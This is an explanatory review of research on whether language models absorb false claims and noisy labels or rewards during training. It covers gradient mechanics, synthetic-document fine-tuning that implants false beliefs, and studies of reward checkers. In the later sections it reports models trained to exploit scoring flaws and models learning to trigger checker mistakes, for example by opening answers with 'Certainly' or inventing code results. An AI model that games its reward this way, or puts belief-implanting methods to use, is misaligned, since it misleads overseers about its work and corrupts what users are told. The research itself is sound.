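Greater capability should also help when the evidence is public knowledge. A model that has learned about Morgan Freeman's films can recognise the joke about atheism, and one trained on forty reliable pages about the bridge can recognise 1923 as a mistake. Greater capability is less certain to help with popular misconceptions, because the false version may be better known than the true one.

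Some of the evidence that a comment is sarcastic or false is missing from the data the model receives. Neither a person nor a larger model can judge a comment on a photograph without seeing the photograph. A developer could fix this by keeping posts together with their images, links and whole threads, which would improve the data without removing any sarcastic posts.

In the remaining cases, the text doesn't give any reader enough evidence to recognise the sarcasm or falsehood. Examples include the tweet about the book signing and many uses of "Yeah, right" on its own. Some ordinary factual errors are also impossible to detect from the text. If only one web page gives the year a village bridge opened, and that year is wrong but plausible, nothing in the text reveals the mistake. The best any model can do in such cases is remain unsure.

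## Whether recognising an error prevents learning it

A model that can identify a text as sarcastic or false when tested could still learn the text's errors during training, when nobody asks it to judge the text.

Experiments suggest that models can learn an error even when they can recognise it. Models have learned false claims from documents that they rated as fake when asked, and even from documents that opened with a warning. Models can also learn to take in less from an unreliable source, but the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which other training text showed that the source was unreliable.

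### What one training step does

A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any number, and a standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. Calculus shows how the loss, −log p for the token that actually came next, changes as each score rises:

slope for the token that came next = p(token) − 1

slope for any other token = p(token)

*Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) derives the slope of the loss with respect to each token's score. Training moves each score against that slope. It raises the score of the token in the text in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability.

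Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Berlin" 1%. If the training text continues with "Berlin", that token's score gets an upward push of 0.99, the score for "Paris" gets a downward push of 0.90, and the remaining tokens share a downward push of 0.09. If the text had continued with "Paris", the upward push on its score would have been only 0.10, about a tenth of the push on "Berlin". According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the same rule applies when developers fine-tune a model on chosen replies.

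The model's judgment enters this rule only through the probability p, and the less likely a model finds a false word, the more strongly training pushes the model toward it. In reinforcement learning, *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) found that the total adjustment to a model's parameters also grows roughly in proportion to 1 − p.

A push toward "Berlin" in one document matters to users only if it changes answers elsewhere. It can, because the same parameters produce the scores for every text. For a small training step on a document, the effect on a later question is approximately:

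change in loss on the question = −(step size) × (gradient on the document · gradient on the question)

A gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the sum is large and positive, the gradients are *aligned*, and learning the document also makes the model more likely to give the document's answer to the question. If the sum is near zero, the model can learn the document without changing its answer.

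Detection could help by affecting this alignment. If a model uses different parameters for a joke thread and a cook's question, it can learn that jokers recommend glue without becoming more likely to recommend it to the cook. It would then have stored the advice as conditional on its source or tone. This requires the model to represent the difference between the two kinds of text, but representing it does not guarantee separate gradients.

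Models that learn a surprising text can carry what they learned into unrelated contexts. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 unusual texts, one at a time, including each text in 20 to 40 consecutive training steps. One text about hurricanes ended by associating joy with the color vermilion. After learning it, a model also suggested vermilion as the color of polluted water, sand and human skin. This kind of spread happened mainly when the model had given the key word a probability below about 1 in 1,000 before training. It was much weaker when the text was only in the prompt. Discarding the largest parameter changes was one way to cut the spread by at least half while still letting the models learn the text.

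### Claims implanted with synthetic documents

To see whether a model learns claims it could recognize as false, researchers can write documents around such claims and train on them. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model generates many documents that take a chosen claim for granted, and researchers train another model on them to see whether it comes to act on the claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the method to implant 24 false claims, which ranged from plausible to absurd:

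| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Earlier event, told wrongly | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Absurd | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues started from a description of a world in which it was true, including background, evidence and consequences. They used a language model to turn this description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and used them to train Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been trained as an assistant. They usually implanted one claim at a time.

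They then tested whether the model *believed* the claim, meaning that it treated the claim like a fact from ordinary training and didn't just repeat it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for a smart oven, explain the safety rules in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models mostly answered as if the false claim were true, except when it was absurd.

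The models also mostly kept their belief in the claims when challenged directly. Slocum and colleagues told them that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but this lowered belief only slightly. When another language model argued against the claim over four turns, the trained models usually held their position and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Reasoning in writing before answering did not help either, as Qwen3-32B changed its position in at most 10% of its reasoning. In one case it wrote that 350°F was the common advice for cakes, then settled on 450°F.

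The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal state. For most claims, these classifiers labeled the implanted falsehood true and the real fact false. A stricter classifier, whose training included other implanted falsehoods, could pick out most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that a model can represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. For example, their documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the classifier may have relied on that.

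The most direct evidence that a model can learn an error and still recognise it comes from the false law of gravity. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false.

### Warnings that made little difference

Before training, Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate how synthetic, or machine-written, the documents looked. For most claims it rated them as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that carried an explicit warning. The model still learned the claims when it was trained on the documents. Training also weakened its ability to recognise them as synthetic, which might have protected it. The trained models rated documents about their own claim as more realistic than the original model had, and for some plausible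 claims as more realistic than real web pages.

When the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, the models came to believe the claims about equally. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the drop may not have been because they sounded less authoritative.

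Even open warnings mostly failed to stop the models from learning false claims. In one version, every document began with a statement that it had been "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". In another, a longer introduction also identified which parts were false. When asked, the models easily recognized that such documents were untrustworthy. After training, the warnings reduced belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others.

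Success could be predicted from how likely the original model found the claim, which Slocum and colleagues measured in two ways. When they asked the model to rate the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10, the ratings predicted later belief rather poorly. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to a true and a false answer worked better, explaining about 60% of the variation on most tests.

Absurd claims were harder to implant, even though training pushes harder toward unlikely words. That push can't exceed 1, so it is barely stronger for a word with a probability of one in a million (almost exactly 1) than for a word at 1% (0.99). But to reach a probability of 50%, the less likely word's score must rise by about 13.8 relative to the other words, compared with 4.6 for the word at 1%. An absurd claim also conflicts with many other things the model has learned. In line with this, additional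 documents kept helping to implant the absurd claims after the plausible ones no longer needed them. Belief in one absurd claim fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones.

Larger models were no better protected from learning the false claims. Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief stayed level with size on open questions, where nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, and rose with size on harder tests. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which the researchers trained on invented conversations, belief was strongest in the largest model. Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalize better from a small amount of training data, which would help them learn false claims as well as true ones. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones could behave differently.

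### How far the result reaches

A joke on Reddit has far less support than the 40,000 documents used in these experiments. Models typically came to believe a false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens, and none of the new training text supported the truth. But in pretraining, models see accurate pages about the same subject alongside the false ones throughout. The experiments are therefore better evidence about errors that many writers share, such as a popular misconception, than about one person's prank.

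The variety of the training documents also affects how widely models use a false claim. When Slocum and colleagues used paraphrases of a single description instead of a range of documents, the models still gave the false answer to direct questions but used it much less in related tasks. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a similar gap after training eight models on up to 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time.

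They then used each model's answers in a game. A fixed rule chose one of eight city cards based on the model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four named cities. The rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for models trained on false statements than for models trained on true ones. The models had learned to complete a sentence, but they applied its claim far less often in another form.

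In other cases, a model still preferred the true capital when asked directly, but its answers in the game had shifted enough to change its choice. Further training on the truth restored the fact but not the decisions that depended on it. A developer who corrects an error and checks only the direct question could miss errors that remain in the model's decisions.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that claimed police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. After training on the false posts, the models said in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The models often repeated the story without the original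 number. The effect took only 100 passages, under 2% of the training text, but these came at the end of training, when a model is more likely to retain them than if they had appeared early in pretraining.

Implanted beliefs may also have less effect than expected in later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes giving Llama 3.3 70B about 56,000 documents that presented exploiting flaws in a scoring system as compatible with good behavior. This did not protect the model from broader misbehavior when later training taught it to exploit such flaws.

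### Models that learned which source to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that a model can adjust how much it learns from a source. They asked how far models *internalize* a text, meaning they treat its content as true when later answering other questions. A model that has internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell someone who wants to visit the tower to go to Rome.

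The researchers gave famous people made-up names and fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions and questions. A definition might be that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and a separate example might be a question about what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". Each definition began with one of two tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if "abc" was defined as Socrates with the unreliable tag, the answers about abc were wrong for Socrates. Because the tags were random strings of letters, the model could learn which was reliable only from the examples.

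In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new names, marked with the same tags, but not on questions about those names. It then answered questions about these names better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference. The model also predicted both kinds of definition equally well in training, so a developer watching the loss would not have noticed that it was internalizing one kind more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

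Alignment between gradients may explain this. Before the second stage, the researchers measured the gradients for the new definitions and for questions about the same names. The two sets of gradients were more closely aligned when the definition had the reliable tag, so a training step on such a definition would also have moved the model's answers further in the same direction.

The size of the effect depended on how informative the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether each definition agreed with the answers. When the tags were informative in 95% of cases, the model sometimes followed the tag over the evidence, and it internalized wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than right ones with the unreliable tag. A model that learns this way could absorb an error from a usually reliable source even if other text contradicts it.

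The effect was stronger in larger Pythia models and became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. This may have been partly because larger models had learned more about the people in the test. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that an answer contradicts the definition.

The protection was far from complete. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on questions about names with an unreliable definition than on questions about names with no definition, so it had learned something from the false definitions despite the evidence against them. The effect also weakened when the model processed more examples per training step, though all its results got worse too. This could matter for large models, which developers usually train with very many examples per step.

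When Krasheninnikov and colleagues introduced a third tag that the model had never seen and asked directly who the new names stood for, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable one. This is hard to explain, because if the model had simply learned to trust the reliable tag, the new tag should have come second. It did come second when the researchers combined the two stages into one. They also stress that their data were artificial and that they had not reproduced the effect with the kind of text developers use.

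### How both results can hold

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models took the source into account, while Slocum and colleagues' models largely ignored it. The experiments differed in what the rest of the training text revealed about the source. In the experiments with tags, one tag helped to predict the answers to thousands of questions and the other did not. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) likewise describes the finding as a preference that appears when other training examples follow from the reliable source and contradict the unreliable one. Slocum and colleagues' documents came with no such examples, so a model that ignored the warnings or the names of institutions predicted the rest of the text just as well.

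This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama was trained on an enormous amount of text before the experiment. That text must often have included statements labeled false and later contradicted, and Llama could explain the warnings when asked. If pretraining teaches models to learn less from text labeled false, the warnings should have had a larger effect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested something similar by training only on new definitions, with "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model internalized the "is" definitions better when asked directly who a name stood for, but not when asked about facts such as the person's country. Pretraining seems to give ordinary negation some effect on learning, but not a reliable one.

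The large number of documents may also have hidden an effect of the warnings. If a warning halved what a model learns from each document, 40,000 documents with warnings would teach it as much as 20,000 without them, which is still more than the 10,000 that were enough for the more plausible claims. The warnings would noticeably reduce learning only for the absurd claims, which needed more documents, and those were the claims for which the warnings worked. Slocum and colleagues did not test this explanation. Repeating the warnings with 2,000 or 5,000 documents would show whether models ignore them or learn more slowly because of them.

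The findings on model size are also compatible. Larger models were better at learning which tag was reliable and at least as good at learning false claims from consistent documents. In both cases they learned more from the patterns in their training text, so whether this makes them more accurate depends on those patterns.

On the web, a satirical newspaper's name might work like the unreliable tag, because it appears next to stories that many other pages contradict. A deadpan joke in a serious cooking thread is more like Slocum and colleagues' documents, because nothing connected with it has proved unreliable before. Widespread conspiracy theories could even reverse the protection. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model may treat sources that consistently support one another as reliable even if all of them are wrong.

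### Reading a false text and training on it

A model that reads a false claim in its prompt can use the surrounding text to judge it, and its parameters do not change. Credibility matters more here than in training. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when texts in a prompt conflict, models clearly prefer sources with a better reputation. But in *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarized a subject from two sources and were told to ignore the unreliable one. When that source was Reddit, it still influenced 57% to 67% of summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on which reliable source it was paired with.

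Models also draw conclusions more flexibly from text they are reading than from text they were trained on. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) cites several studies that support this. For example, a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A, although it can usually work this out if the sentence is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), models could more easily use the conclusions they drew while reading once those conclusions were added to their fine-tuning data. Satire may be a similar case. A model reading an article can conclude that it is satirical and therefore probably false, but training on the article does not require the model to draw that conclusion.

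Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to remove this difference. They put a false fact in a marked field of the prompt and checked whether a model acted on it as its own knowledge. The original model, Qwen3-8B, rarely did. When it went along with the fact, it almost always said the fact came from the prompt. The researchers also used a tool that translates a model's internal state into the words it points toward. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact.

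They then fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents about many false facts, each document with its fact in the marked field. On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, the share of answers that acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after 10,000. The internal signs of falsehood dropped to about the level for true facts. The model had learned to accept whatever the field contained.

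This acceptance was weaker than belief implanted by training on a single claim. In particular, the model gave up the fact more often when a user pushed back. Further training that penalized any mention of the prompt made the answers look more like real belief, but Sutradhar and Roger caution that this training may only have taught the model not to name its source. They tested models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and expect that more capable models could be harder to convince.

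For comparison, they also trained separate models, each on documents about one false fact, much as Slocum and colleagues had done. Each model still showed internal signs of falsehood in response to other false facts, but not to the one it had been trained on. Learning a false claim therefore left the models' general ability to detect falsehood largely intact, so a good score on a general detection test would not show which false claims a model had absorbed.

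A further check shows that a model can learn from false documents without applying their content to ordinary questions. The check used three learning rates, which set the size of each parameter adjustment. At the lowest rate, the model treated the false facts it had trained on as true when they were in the prompt, but was no more likely than before to do so when they were absent. At the two higher rates, it treated them as true in both cases. The final training mixture also included ordinary requests without a false fact, which rewarded the model for answering as it had before.

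The training rule suggests why the prompt can help. If the prompt already states the false fact, the false words in the document are easier to predict, so training does less to raise their probability. The document can then teach the model to follow the prompt instead of changing what it knows. Slocum and colleagues found something similar in invented conversations. When the instructions stated the false claims and told the model to pretend they were true, the model did not believe them once the instructions were removed. Labeling a conversation false did not prevent the model from believing plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend led the model to store the content as part of a role. The instructions may also have made the false replies easy to predict, leaving little to learn.

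Telling the model to pretend did not fully prevent it from believing the false claims when they came in documents instead of conversations. Pretraining text consists mostly of documents, and sarcastic posts rarely open with instructions to treat them as a performance. A developer would have to add those instructions, and would first need to know which posts were sarcastic.

### What detection does and does not imply

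If a model can recognize an error when asked, it follows that:

- The model can represent some difference between the error and reliable text, which it would need in order to store the error as conditional on its source.
- A developer can use the model's judgment before training, to remove or label text. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), choosing fine-tuning examples by what the model itself seemed to know often made its answers more accurate than choosing them by outside sources.
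- The model has a chance of rejecting the error when it meets it in a prompt, although instructions to ignore a bad source often fail.

It does not follow that:

- Training on the error will change the model less. If the model finds the false words unlikely, each of them gets a stronger push.
- The model will avoid using the error in other tasks, as the false law of gravity shows.
- A larger model will be safer, since it may learn both the warning signs and the false claim more easily.
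- The model will still recognize the error after training on it.

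## What wrong labels and wrong feedback do to a trained model

Wrong labels in fine-tuning and wrong scores in reinforcement learning can teach a model false claims, and can also lower its accuracy on the task the developer is training it to do.

How much wrong labels and wrong feedback harm a trained model depends mostly on the pattern of the mistakes. Models tolerate a good deal of random error in both labels and scores. Mistakes that resemble one another do more harm, and the most harmful are scoring mistakes that a model can learn to trigger.

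### General patterns first, exceptions later

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to sort reviews into positive and negative, and 20 of 100 glowing reviews carry the label "negative" by mistake. Let p be the probability that the model gives "positive". Each right label pushes the score for "positive" up by 1 − p, and each wrong one pushes it down by p:

net push = 80(1 − p) − 20p = 80 − 100p

Training pushes p up until it reaches 80%. If the model couldn't tell the reviews apart, training would end there. A model that picks the more likely label would still call all 100 reviews positive, which is correct.

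Real reviews differ in their details, though. Once the model has learned that praise means "positive", it can reduce the loss further only by memorizing exceptions, such as the "negative" label on the review with the broken lamp. It may then label the next positive review that mentions a lamp "negative" too.

Much of what researchers know about wrong labels comes from work on image recognition. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) cites two early results. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) showed that large neural networks can fit arbitrary labels, so they can memorize any error if they train for long enough. Rolnick and colleagues (2017) found that networks could still learn the right categories when wrong labels outnumbered right ones, but needed more data.

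Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, report that Liu and colleagues (2020) found networks learn clean patterns before they memorize wrong labels, which is why stopping training early helps. Tänzer and colleagues (2022) found a similar order in the language model BERT, with a settling phase between the clean patterns and the wrong labels.

Extra capacity could therefore be a disadvantage, since it leaves more room for memorizing. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters usually resisted label noise better than adjusting the whole model, which they attributed to the limited room for memorizing. But when Li and Sen tried this method on GPT-2 with 40% wrong labels, the model scored 73.9%, slightly below the 75.5% it reached when they adjusted the whole model.

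### What wrong labels cost

Li and Sen fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion) on three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and translating English into French. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples. A wrong label was a flipped judgment, the answer to a different question or an unrelated French sentence. For comparison, they left the labels unchanged and added typing or grammar mistakes to the input text.

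The sentiment scores in the table are accuracy percentages. The other scores measure overlap with a reference answer or translation, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Task and model | Clean | 20% wrong labels | 30% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels | 40% with typos | 40% with grammar mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
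| Sentiment, Llama 2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama 2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama 2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

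At 40%, wrong labels did more harm than typing or grammar mistakes in every row. Apart from one odd jump for GPT-2, such mistakes never moved a score by more than 3 points, which fits what Alajrami found with garbled instructions.

When 40% of labels were flipped, Qwen2 fell to 57.7% on sentiment, not much better than guessing, even though most labels were still correct. It may have had too few examples to outweigh the errors, or it may have memorized too many of the wrong labels. Larger models did not consistently hold up better. Llama 2 lost less than Qwen2 on all three tasks, but on sentiment the much smaller GPT-2 also lost less than Qwen2.

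Some of the results are hard to believe. Llama 2 scored higher on questions with 40% wrong labels than with 30%, and higher on sentiment with 30% wrong labels than with none. Li and Sen repeated the accuracy measurement with other random seeds for only one setting, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single result.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. To find where the noise had its effect, Li and Sen also compared each layer of a model trained on noisy examples with the same layer of a model trained on clean ones. The early layers were almost identical. The later layers, which held most of the information about the task, differed more, and wrong labels caused the largest differences. Qwen2's translation model was an exception. Attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token draws on the others, changed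 little.

Wrong labels seem to affect how a model turns a text into an answer more than how it reads the text. The model's internal states shifted even when its answer to a test example stayed the same, so accuracy alone understates how much the noise changed the model.

### Labels written by a language model

Many developers now have a language model write the labels. Khan and Misri, who work at Intel, measured how many model-labeled examples a small model needs and how many of them can be wrong. Their model, Laya, has about 395 million parameters. It reads a message and a question, such as which department should handle the message, and picks one of the listed options. Qwen3.8-27B wrote messages to fit chosen answers, then answered the question for each message without being given the intended answer. Khan and Misri kept an example only if Qwen's answer matched the intended one.

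| Training examples | Accuracy on new messages |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4% |
| 143 | 74.3% |
| 564 | 79.8% |
| 1,413 | 84.8% |
| 2,108 | 87.0% |
| 2,818 | 86.9% |

The first 143 examples brought more than a quarter of the total gain. Reaching 82% took about 860 examples, or 24 for each answer option. The test messages came from the same generator as the training messages, so messages from real customers would probably require more examples.

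Khan and Misri then corrupted the labels of the full set. With 10% random errors, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, and with 20% it fell by 3.4 points. They also tried structured errors, replacing the right answer with the wrong option that models trained on clean labels were most likely to choose. For example, they relabeled login problems as password problems. At 20%, structured errors lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, nearly as much as the 8.7 points lost to 40% random errors.

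With 20% random errors, the 2,818 examples were worth about 1,100 clean ones, or 2.6 noisy examples for each clean one. This is close to the 2.8 that the formula for random errors gives for questions with two answers. With structured errors, the same set was worth only about 455 clean ones.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run. Unlike the random errors, the structured errors always used the same wrong option, and that option was easy to confuse with the right one. Khan and Misri did not test which of these two differences caused the damage.

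Khan and Misri checked which kind of labeling error a model is likely to make. A model from another family disagreed with the labels on 3.5% of the test questions. In 33 of these disagreements, the question had named options. The second model chose the tempting wrong option in 16 of them, compared with about 9 if it had picked among the wrong options at random. Model labelers' mistakes therefore lean toward the more harmful, structured kind. Still, Khan and Misri estimate that even if 3.5% of labels had structured errors, accuracy would fall by only 1.3 points. About 89% of Laya's mistakes were on questions where both labelers agreed, so label errors were not the main limit on its accuracy.

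A more capable model lost fewer points when trained on the same wrong labels, but its advantage was smaller when the errors followed a pattern. Khan and Misri also trained a simple classifier based on words and letter sequences. With 20% random errors, it lost 6.9 points, twice as much as Laya, the more capable model. With patterned errors, the simple classifier lost 10.1 points and Laya lost 7.4.

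A stronger model wrote better labels in the *CuratorKIT* experiment, but Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found the opposite in one case. They trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored, then trained it further on its own answers. The further training made it exploit flaws less often. They then replaced some of its answers with answers from a weaker or a stronger model. The table shows how much the exploiting changed, in the units they report. A more negative number is better because it means less exploiting.

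| Source of the replacement answers | None replaced | A quarter replaced | Half replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker labeler (8 billion parameters) | −19.5 | −27.8 | −39.0 |
| Stronger labeler (70 billion) | −24.9 | −11.7 | −2.4 |

Africa and Mani suggest three reasons, all conjectural. The weaker model's answers may have been more varied, the stronger model's answers may have been too unlike the trained model's own, or answers from a model of the same size may have better suited the trained model's internal representations.

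The result is shaky. The two rows should match where no answers were replaced, but they differ by 5.4 points. The weaker labeler's largest reduction, 39.0%, is greater than the starting rate of 22.78% that Africa and Mani give, so it is unclear what the numbers measure. They also describe the weaker labeler inconsistently, once as a base model and once as an instruction-tuned one. Exploiting flaws also differs from answering wrongly, so the result provides little evidence about accuracy.

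### How a wrong score enters training

A common method of reinforcement learning, GRPO, samples several of the model's answers to the same question and compares each one's score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model gives four answers and the first two are right. An accurate checker scores them 1, 1, 0, 0, which gives the right answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the checker instead rejects the second answer because it is written as "0.5" rather than the answer key's "1/2", and mistakenly accepts the third, the second answer's advantage becomes −1 and the third's becomes +1. Training then discourages a right answer and reinforces a mistake that the model itself generated.

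If no program can check the answers, developers often ask people to compare them. A rater picks the better of two answers, and a separate *reward model* learns to give scores that predict the choice:

p(rater prefers A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 95% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model should score A about 2.9 higher. If a random fifth of the choices are then reversed by mistake, A wins only 77% of the time and the gap shrinks to 1.2. Random errors like these weaken the signal without reversing it. But if raters tend to favor answers that flatter them, the reward model learns to score flattery as quality.

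Recent evidence on wrong preferences is thin. Gupta and Joshi (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026) survey 58 studies of faulty automatic scoring and mention only one relevant result on preferences. In some settings, errors that depended on features of the answers badly hurt a method designed to cope with noise. In a related experiment, Africa and Mani taught models to confirm users' sums, then trained each model on those of its own answers that an outside reward model selected. Only 2 of 20 runs made the models less likely to confirm wrong sums, though the rate of confirming them rose by just 1.5 points on average.

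There is much more evidence on automatic checkers, and they make many mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Xu and colleagues, which found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by rule-based checkers were correct. Language models acting as judges more often make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong answers. On one set of math problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

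### Good enough or destructive

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and scored each program by the tests it passed. They randomly chose groups of answers and inverted every test result in them. The model trained without inverted results scored 89.0 out of 100 on new problems. Inverting up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than 1 point and inverting 30% lowered it by 2 points, but the losses were much larger from 40% upward. With only 90 test problems, the margin of error at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points.

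Theory predicts this tolerance, since random mistakes should slow learning without changing its direction as long as a checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Lv and colleagues (2025) found something similar in mathematics, according to Gupta and Joshi. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a standard test after training with inverted scores for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with accurate scores. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the scores were inverted, which the theory does not predict.

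It also matters whether an error affects a whole group of answers or a single answer. Qwen3 ended at 86.3 when Plesner and colleagues inverted the results for 10% of individual answers, compared with 88.3 when they inverted 10% of whole groups. This is probably because a good model often gets every answer in a group right. An accurate checker then gives all of them the same score, so the model learns nothing from that group, and inverting all the scores doesn't change this. But if the checker wrongly rejects one of eight right answers, that answer gets an advantage of −2.6 and training strongly discourages it.

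The other paper, Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), replaced answers in the answer key with wrong answers that a language model had given. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered the average score on five math tests by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of it was. Methods that correct for random errors did not help, even when they had the true error rate. The trained model is likely to make the same mistakes as other models, so the checker often rewards them. The two papers are compatible because Plesner and colleagues inverted scores at random, while Zhu and Kang's errors followed the mistakes that models make.

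Good results with noisy rewards can also be misleading. When Shao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.8% of the time. Other researchers attribute the gains to the training method or the strength of the model, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so it is unclear how far the evidence that models tolerate noise applies to other models.

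The checker's capability can also matter. When Plesner and colleagues had a language model predict the test results instead of running the programs, a 30-billion-parameter checker led to a best score of 87.1, and a 4-billion-parameter checker led to 70.4. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

A fine-tuning label is fixed, but whether a checker makes a mistake depends on what the model writes, so the checker's error rate can change during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, adding one chosen flaw at a time to an accurate checker.

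Rejecting correct answers did little lasting harm. One checker rejected every answer in English, so the models received almost no reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words, which made the language-identification program misclassify its answers as non-English. Both models then learned arithmetic.

Wrongly accepting answers was more dangerous. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin its answers with "Certainly", and its accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. Once every answer earned full marks, the model had nothing left to learn from. When the trigger word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had begun to write code it could not run and then invent the result.

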